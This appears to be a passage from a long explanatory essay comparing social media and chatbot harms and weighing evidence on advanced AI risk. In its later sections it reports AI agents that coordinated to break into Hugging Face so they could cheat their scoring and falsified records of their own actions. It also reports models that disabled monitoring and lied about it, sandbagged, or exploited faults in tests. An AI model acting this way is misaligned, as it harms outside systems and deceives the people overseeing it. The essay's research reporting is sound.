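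No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Real developers also train on many signals besides user approval. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, didn't produce significantly more harm, which the team attributes to unstable training. So the study doesn't confirm the earlier finding about feeds, that software manipulates more when it plans further ahead. It does show that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it. A chatbot can also tailor what it writes to each of them, which a feed can't do.

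### Persuasion

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, but advertisers and political campaigns pay to change people's minds, and AI has become very good at that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations.

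In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters came back and trained against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

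The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message and answered at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

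In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on new donations.

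These experiments show what a company could sell if it let clients pay for persuasion, but they don't show that ordinary chatbot use changes people's politics. The researchers told the AI to persuade and paid strangers to talk to it, with policy conversations typically lasting 14 minutes. Most people open a chatbot with a question of their own. The effect of a single conversation wears off, but people keep coming back to chatbots, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it. The results also give little support to the idea that AI companions persuade because they feel like friends. The AI persuaded people with facts and claims, some of them wrong, and the study didn't test long relationships.

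### Young users and the courts

According to Pew Research Center figures cited by NDTV, 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot, most commonly to look things up or get help with schoolwork. About 47% have used one for fun and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The most serious cases have gone to court. Megan Garcia sued the companion app Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and blames Adam's "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Many of the private suits against OpenAI are part of a single coordinated proceeding in California, and families were pressing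 their cases in a San Francisco courtroom in late 2026, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the October suits closely resemble the earlier ones against Meta. The states point to sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

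Some individual cases fit that theory better than others. The parents of a 13-year-old called Emma in court papers say she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Google's Gemini chatbot and asked it how to stop, which sounds like compulsive use of social media. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias's parents say he used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, and that over his last three months its talk of philosophy reinforced dark ideas about life and death. If they are right, what the chatbot wrote mattered more than how long he spent with it, and a cap on screen time might not have helped him.

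These remain allegations, and even a proven case wouldn't show how common such harm is. Among a billion weekly users, some will take their own lives for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Lawyers bring the most serious cases, so nobody can estimate a rate from them. To estimate one, researchers would have to compare similar young people who do and don't use chatbots heavily, ideally by assigning their use at random.

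Lawmakers are already acting without that evidence. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software. The law lets people who are harmed sue, and Emma's parents are relying on it in their case against Google, as Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports. In Congress, bills on children's privacy, chatbot conversations and AI toys have passed Senate subcommittees with support from both parties, but they are still far from becoming law.

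### Reasons to expect a better outcome

Many customers pay AI companies directly, a source of income that social media mostly lacked. OpenAI shows ads only on its free and cheapest plans. A subscriber who gets what she needs in five minutes and renews next month is a better customer than one who chats all night, because every reply uses computing power. This weakens the incentive to waste people's time, but not the incentive to please them, since flattery may also help sell subscriptions. Subscription income also doesn't protect people who use ChatGPT without paying, whom Shomair expects to far outnumber subscribers.

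Chatbots also do more obvious good than social media. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in a story on NDTV that it is "much easier to point to the upsides" of AI for teenagers. A night-time limit that makes sense for Instagram could cut off a student who is using a chatbot as a tutor. That is a good reason to regulate what chatbots do with children, and not only when they are available. It doesn't resolve the concerns of the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who worries about children becoming attached to chatbots and relying on them to do their thinking. Homework help could make that reliance worse.

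Safeguards have come sooner, too. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. These accounts rule out romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Instagram introduced teen accounts in 2024, twelve years after Meta bought it. AI companies took far fewer years to add protections, but the difference is smaller when counted in users, because ChatGPT grew so quickly that a large share of teenagers had used chatbots before these protections existed.

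### Dangers that engagement doesn't explain

Advertising and training on user approval explain much of what can go wrong between a person and a chatbot, including flattery, dependence and sales talk that passes for advice, but little of what makes people fear a catastrophe. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a capable model, and he would be just as dangerous if every AI company gave up ads and thumbs-up ratings. The pursuit of engagement doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face either, since they had no user there to flatter or keep online. Companies that sell agents to businesses earn money when the agents finish their work. Their proxy goals are things like passing a software test, which can go wrong in ways unrelated to anyone's attention.

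Persuasion is a partial exception. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI system with the wrong goals could use it on the people checking its work. Companies that make AI more persuasive to sell things could therefore make loss of control more likely.

Competition links the two kinds of harm more broadly than the pursuit of engagement does. The states suing OpenAI accuse it of hurrying from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and Emma's parents say Google rushed out a model it knew was dangerous so it could catch up with its rivals. If those accusations are true, the same haste could produce a chatbot that harms a teenager or an agent that its owner can't stop. The commercial argument therefore works as a warning about competition, but it is much weaker as a claim that the pursuit of engagement causes AI's dangers. A ban on chatbot ads, for example, might help children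 a lot but would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control.

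## How much harm social media has been shown to do

Researchers have had longer to study social media than chatbots. They have paid tens of thousands of people to quit social media, rearranged the feeds of thousands more and traced Facebook's arrival campus by campus. The average harm they have found is real but small. That average leaves out some of the worst things that happen on platforms, and it may also miss harm that affects a whole group at once. Nobody has yet run the long randomised trials that would show how often chatbots hurt people.

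### Why correlation settles little

Teenagers who use social media heavily tend to report more distress. What they see may upset them, unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, or trouble at home may cause both. Most research doesn't show which explanation is right. A 2022 review collected 226 studies of such correlations, but more studies of the same kind would add little, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the studies share.

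In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared the results of a randomised experiment with estimates of the same effect from the usual non-experimental methods. They made these estimates with data from the same study, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones of similar background and by following each person over time. The estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

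National trends have a similar weakness. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, while social media was spreading, but many other things also changed in those ten years.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges gradually, using college email addresses to keep everyone else out, until it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health. For two and a half years some campuses had Facebook and others were still waiting, which allowed a simple subtraction:

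effect = (change in distress where Facebook arrived) − (change over the same period where it had not)

If distress rose by five points on the first set of campuses and by three on the second, the estimate would be two points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between colleges and anything that affected all students alike, such as a bad job market. The estimate would be wrong if distress was already changing differently across the colleges, which is a reasonable worry because selective colleges got Facebook earlier. The team therefore allowed for different trends. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time, and found that longer exposure went with worse effects.

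Facebook's arrival on campus worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues equate this with a rise from 25 to 27 depressed students in every hundred, as measured by a standard depression questionnaire. Depression diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose among the students the researchers judged most susceptible to mental illness. They calculate that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they say this figure depends on relatively strong assumptions.

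The most likely cause is that students felt worse when they compared themselves with their peers. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about how often they took other drugs, which is consistent with what people posted on Facebook at the time.

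Facebook had no news feed for nearly all of this period, so no recommender system was choosing posts to keep these students engaged. That counts somewhat against the technical claim in the precursor argument. It's also a reason not to treat 0.085 SD as an estimate of Instagram's effect on students now.

### Paying people to quit

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. All were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everybody knew they were in a study about quitting. Some of the team worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

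Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break from Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and the longer break from Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result missed the team's preset threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they were testing.

To see what 0.060 SD amounts to, line up 1,000 Facebook users from the lowest mood to the highest. Quitting moves the person in the middle past about 24 others, from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. The raw answers give another picture. The team scored "never" as 0, "rarely" as 1, "sometimes" as 2, "often" as 3 and "all of the time" as 4, and quitting Facebook raised the average happiness score by 0.053. Across 1,000 people, that makes 53 steps up the scale:

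0.053 × 1,000 = 53

Of 1,000 people, 53 might have gone from being happy "sometimes" to being happy "often" while the other 947 felt no different. The average would be nearly the same if about 13 people had gone from "never" to "all of the time" and the rest had felt no different.

Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, more than four times as much as quitting Facebook. Quitting social media may help some groups more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than any other group by age and sex, while on Facebook people over 35 gained most. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they need further testing.

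People in the experiment who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Much of the experiment therefore compared using Facebook or Instagram with using apps such as TikTok and YouTube. The participants were also self-selected, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study.

Smaller experiments have found effects in the same direction. The most striking found a gain in well-being of 0.47 SD after one week off social media, but it had only 140 participants. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of quitting Facebook during the French election of 2022, pools its own result with earlier ones and estimates a gain of 0.05 SD.

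### Feeds and political hostility

Other academics working with Meta tested the feeds themselves during the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), and gave some of them a newest-first feed. As noted earlier, they found no significant effect on party hostility. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with the newest-first feed spent far less time on the platforms and saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but saw more political and untrustworthy material on both platforms. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. This had no detectable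 effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

These results count against the idea that a feed's ranking quickly makes people hostile to each other. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because six weeks or three months of a different feed could hardly undo any effects of ten years of Facebook. But long-term trends also weaken the case against the platforms. Americans' hostility towards the opposing party has been growing since the late 1970s, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online.

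The 2020 experiments may also have missed effects that last after a ranked feed is switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed kept the same political views, while those who switched the other way moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after it was switched off.

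Only about 1,200 of the participants began on the newest-first feed, so the result needs repeating. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties or users' wellbeing. Whether a shift to the right counts as harm depends on one's politics, but people of any party could object that a company's software moved its users' opinions when they hadn't asked for that.

The content of the posts may matter more than whether software ranks them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, built a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of American users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added extra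 ones to other people's. The 1,256 participants who finished rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their respective control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder.

Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with three years or more of American polarization, but this implies a national trend of only about 0.7 degrees a year. The estimates are also imprecise (the first could be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), and participants answered the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasts. Anger and sadness rose and fell only while people were scrolling. Still, the experiment shows that hostile posts make people a little more hostile, which Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter did not show. The audit found that ranking put more of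 these posts in front of people. Ranking hostile posts lower had no detectable effect on the time people spent on X, which weakens any claim that platforms can't afford to do it.

### The collective trap

All the experiments so far changed one person's use or feed and left everyone else's alone. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) tested what people would want if everyone around them quit too, in a study of more than 1,000 American college students with real money at stake. Users wanted an average of $55 to switch off TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students kept it, and $47 for Instagram. But they would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for all the participants at their university, themselves included, and $6 for Instagram.

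The average TikTok user would be $55 worse off if she left the platform alone but $24 better off if everyone left together. She can't make everyone leave, so she stays, and so do the others. She is without TikTok in both cases, so the $79 difference is the cost to her of being off it while everyone else is still on it. Among users who stayed on a platform despite wanting it gone, fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. People who didn't use TikTok wanted it shut down even more than users did, and 83% of them would have paid something for that. By contrast, only 5% of the students would have preferred to live without map apps.

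Judging by their payments, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off with the shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok when asked directly. This may be because a month off the app, with everyone else off it too, appeals to some people who wouldn't want to lose it for good. Instagram's $6 is close to break-even. Bursztyn and colleagues also studied only college students, whose social lives are unusually concentrated in one place. The trap looks real for TikTok on campus, but its size elsewhere is unknown.

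It matters for the rest of the evidence because of what an experiment on individuals leaves out. Write W for a person's wellbeing. Paying scattered individuals to quit measures this:

W(off, others on) − W(on, others on)

A school or a government that is considering a rule for everyone needs a different quantity:

W(off, others off) − W(on, others on)

For the average TikTok user in the students' valuations, the first is −$55 and the second is +$24, so the individual experiment would give the wrong sign. Mood and dollar valuations measure different things. Allcott and colleagues found that people who quit alone felt slightly better, which is hard to reconcile with demanding $55 to quit, unless people misjudge what quitting will be like or want more from a platform than a good mood.

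The same gap could hide harm to mental health. If Instagram has changed how the girls in a school treat one another, a girl who deletes the app still experiences that change at school. The college study captures such group effects because Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Its estimate is about 40% larger than the one from the later experiment that paid people to quit Facebook. Group effects could explain the difference, but the students were also younger than most participants in the later experiment and used a very different version of Facebook.

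### Haidt, Odgers and Orben

Jonathan Haidt's case depends heavily on harm to groups. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that between about 2010 and 2015, smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play with one spent on phones, and that this caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression, especially among girls. He says individual families can't easily fix this because a child without a phone is cut off from friends who have them.

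Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for *Nature* in "The great rewiring" (2024). She replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found either none or small and mixed ones. When they did find a link, she wrote, it was often because teenagers who were already troubled turned to social media. She also fears that blaming platforms draws attention away from other causes of distress, such as poverty and violence, and from young people's need for treatment.

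One of the sceptics' best-known figures comes from Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski. In "The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use" (2019), they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this figure combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and that the link is several times stronger for girls and social media alone. Their objection to combining these is reasonable, but the dispute is over the size of a correlation, and even a larger correlation wouldn't show what causes it.

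In "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020), Orben recalls a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben describes a cycle that has repeated since. A new technology becomes popular with the young, adults worry, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they carry over little theory from the last panic, and before they have good evidence, another technology arrives and attention moves to it.

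People usually reply that earlier false alarms don't make this one false. Radio didn't let a child's classmates send her messages in bed, and some public alarms, such as the one over leaded petrol, turned out to be justified. This answers anyone who uses the history to dismiss Haidt, but it doesn't refute most of Orben's account, because she argues that research arrives too late to settle the question either way. If she is right, concern about AI may now draw researchers away from social media before they have settled the question.

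The experiments don't settle the dispute. Odgers is right that nobody has demonstrated large average effects. Haidt can answer that paying individual adults to quit doesn't test a claim about children in groups, and the result for young women on Instagram gives his view some support. A proper test would randomly assign whole schools, study pupils aged 12 or 13, and run for at least a year. Australia's age limit of 16, in force since December 2025, comes closer to this than most studies because it applies to a whole generation of children at once, but it has no control group.

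### Harms that an average hides

If a platform did terrible damage, 3 standard deviations (SD), to one user in every thousand and none to anybody else, the average harm would be 0.003 SD. Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Facebook, from the largest experiment of its kind, has a margin of error ten times as large, about 0.03 SD either way, so an experiment like theirs could miss this damage completely.

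In financial sexual extortion, a criminal poses as a girl, persuades a teenage boy to send a naked picture, then threatens to show it to his followers unless he pays. Between October 2021 and March 2023, US federal investigators received more than 13,000 reports of such extortion of minors, involving at least 12,600 victims, most of them boys, and at least 20 suicides. Police can establish the cause of the harm by following the messages and payments, without surveys of average mood. They can't say how common the crime is, because many victims tell nobody. Much the same is true of grooming and severe bullying.

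Violence against minorities is another harm where a few events can matter more than a small average effect. Braghieri and colleagues cite two studies that used the spread of VK, a Russian platform, and of Twitter to show that social media increased hate crimes. The gravest example is Myanmar, where Facebook was effectively the internet for many people. Soldiers and nationalists used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's 2017 campaign, which drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. UN investigators considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative and called Facebook a useful instrument for those spreading hate. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence.

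Myanmar's army planned and carried out the killing, and it had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook existed, so nobody can say how many lives Facebook would have saved by acting sooner. Preventing even one in a hundred of the roughly 10,000 deaths would have saved about 100 people.

### How firm the evidence is

It is well established that giving up Facebook for a few weeks makes the average adult user slightly happier, and that criminals and armies have used platforms to do grave harm. There is good but thinner evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, at least for a few days. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to the decline in young people's mental health and to political polarization.

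The biggest gaps in the evidence concern what people worry about most. The strong studies described here cover adults and college students, and hardly any cover TikTok except to measure what people would pay. None follows anyone for more than a few years. Nearly all were done in rich countries, although Myanmar suggests that the worst damage may happen where a platform has few staff who can read the language. Researchers have also rarely compared harms with benefits in the same units, even though about 90% of the students put a positive value on their own access while others kept theirs, and people who gave up Facebook in France knew less about the news. The best available description of platform harms is a small average loss among a very large number of users, plus an uncounted number of individual disasters that could easily make up the larger part of the harm.

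## How dangerous advanced AI is, and how well this is known

Researchers studying Facebook can ask its users how they feel, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers studying that risk must rely on tests of AI models, smaller incidents and expert judgement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. The report covers work published before December 2025, and later events have made parts of it out of date.

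People fear three main dangers. Criminals or governments could misuse AI for attacks, AI systems could escape their owners' control, and AI could slowly weaken institutions or put too much power in a few hands. Each would require a series of events, some of which are far better supported by evidence than others.

### Cyberattacks

An attacker picks a target, finds a flaw in its software, writes code to exploit the flaw, and then moves through the network to whatever he wants to steal or destroy. Each stage takes skill, and skilled people are scarce. If AI can do some of the stages, a beginner can attempt attacks that used to be too difficult for him, and an expert can run several at once.

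AI was already doing much of this work in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. That November, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people making only the critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely on its own.

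The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises two years before a model first completed this attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of the same model, made by Anthropic, succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models it reported on also beat that trend.

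These simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI therefore doesn't claim to know how models would do against a well-defended company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company without human direction, so at least some live systems are vulnerable.

It is much less certain that such abilities will raise the total damage from cyberattacks. One security firm counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than a year earlier, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI probably played a secondary part in the growth of data theft and ransomware. Some of the recorded growth in attacks may also come from better detection. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, as GPT-6 Cyber's discovery of 81 Firefox flaws suggests. But attackers can run freely downloadable models where no company can watch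 them. They also don't need their tools to be reliable, while a hospital can't install an AI security tool that sometimes breaks its network.

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill. AI can clearly help with the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that a 2025 OpenAI model outperformed 94% of the specialists who took a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies added safeguards to their models that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

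Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps people in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

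Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that difference. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is visual and manual, and a novice who can't tell a healthy cell culture from a dying one may not know what to ask a chatbot.

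The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did, so the comparison lost most of its statistical power. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

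The benefit of AI is much clearer on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Practical work therefore seems to be the main obstacle for a beginner. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory, which the laboratory trial did for its participants.

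This is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It provides little evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and could judge a model's advice. Specialised biological software also poses a risk. A survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

### What loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid.

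A harmful tendency could come from a bad proxy goal, as with social media feeds, or from a wrong lesson learned in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The researchers had set the right target, but going to the coin and going to that place had worked equally well in training.

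Laboratory tests have also produced more worrying behaviour. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers designed these situations to draw out bad behaviour, so no one can infer from the results how often it would occur in ordinary use.

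In work published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 couldn't cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. By July, that conclusion looked less certain.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It had also mistakenly given some agents impossible tasks.

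Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They reached the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could trick the scoring software. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their chance of passing their own tests to gather information for the group.

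The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the group's efforts to cheat. Fortune (2026) gave a more reassuring account in July, suggesting that the models might not have considered what they did cheating and quoting a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample also showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software rather than human overseers.

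Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had already left each other notes in May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity in a test, and they decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI shut down the system the agents had compromised, made some repairs and resumed testing two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th. The attack had faded by then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them cheat.

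The agents met Bengio and colleagues' conditions to a limited degree. They were able to get past OpenAI's barriers, they acted against its intentions, and the test environment gave them the opportunity. But OpenAI could presumably have stopped them at any point by ending the test if it had understood what was happening. The incident is strong evidence that agents can misbehave together for days without anyone stepping in, but weak evidence that they could resist people trying to shut them down.

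OpenAI stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards of its public products, and it believes those safeguards would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily check. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder explains that independent researchers would need to run the models and search the training data to find out why the agents behaved as they did. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

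### Time horizons

To escape control for long, AI systems would have to carry out long plans without help. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how close they are. They rest on a simple curve, which can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would therefore be three hours, compared with 12 hours for METR's headline figure.

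A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day and a half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that success is less consistent than the curve suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

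*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. AISI calculates from METR's later data that they have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year.

AI models have become harder to measure as they have improved, because METR can only find a model's limit by giving it tasks that it fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set METR used until this autumn were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

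Cheating makes AI's abilities even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often passed tasks by exploiting faults in the tests. METR (2026) got a time horizon of about 11 hours by counting those attempts as failures, 71 hours by discarding them, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. It considered none of the three figures robust. Kinniment and colleagues used far longer tasks for their November update, but its title still describes AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure".

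Critics doubt that METR's time horizons mean much. *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed too few people from too narrow a circle, and that its tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other parties and seldom penalize mistakes. The second objection matters a great deal for loss of control. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown would face people working against it, and one mistake could expose it, so its time horizon probably overstates its chances. But time horizons describe agents working separately, and the group of agents at OpenAI reached goals that the investigators thought no single agent of similar ability could have reached. The trend in time horizons is good evidence of fast improvement at tidy technical work, but nobody can convert it into a date at which AI could evade control.

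### Gradual damage and concentrated power

AI might also do lasting damage without any single disaster. In the 2024 paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive catastrophes, in which one overwhelming event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and lost jobs build up and worsen one another until a society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

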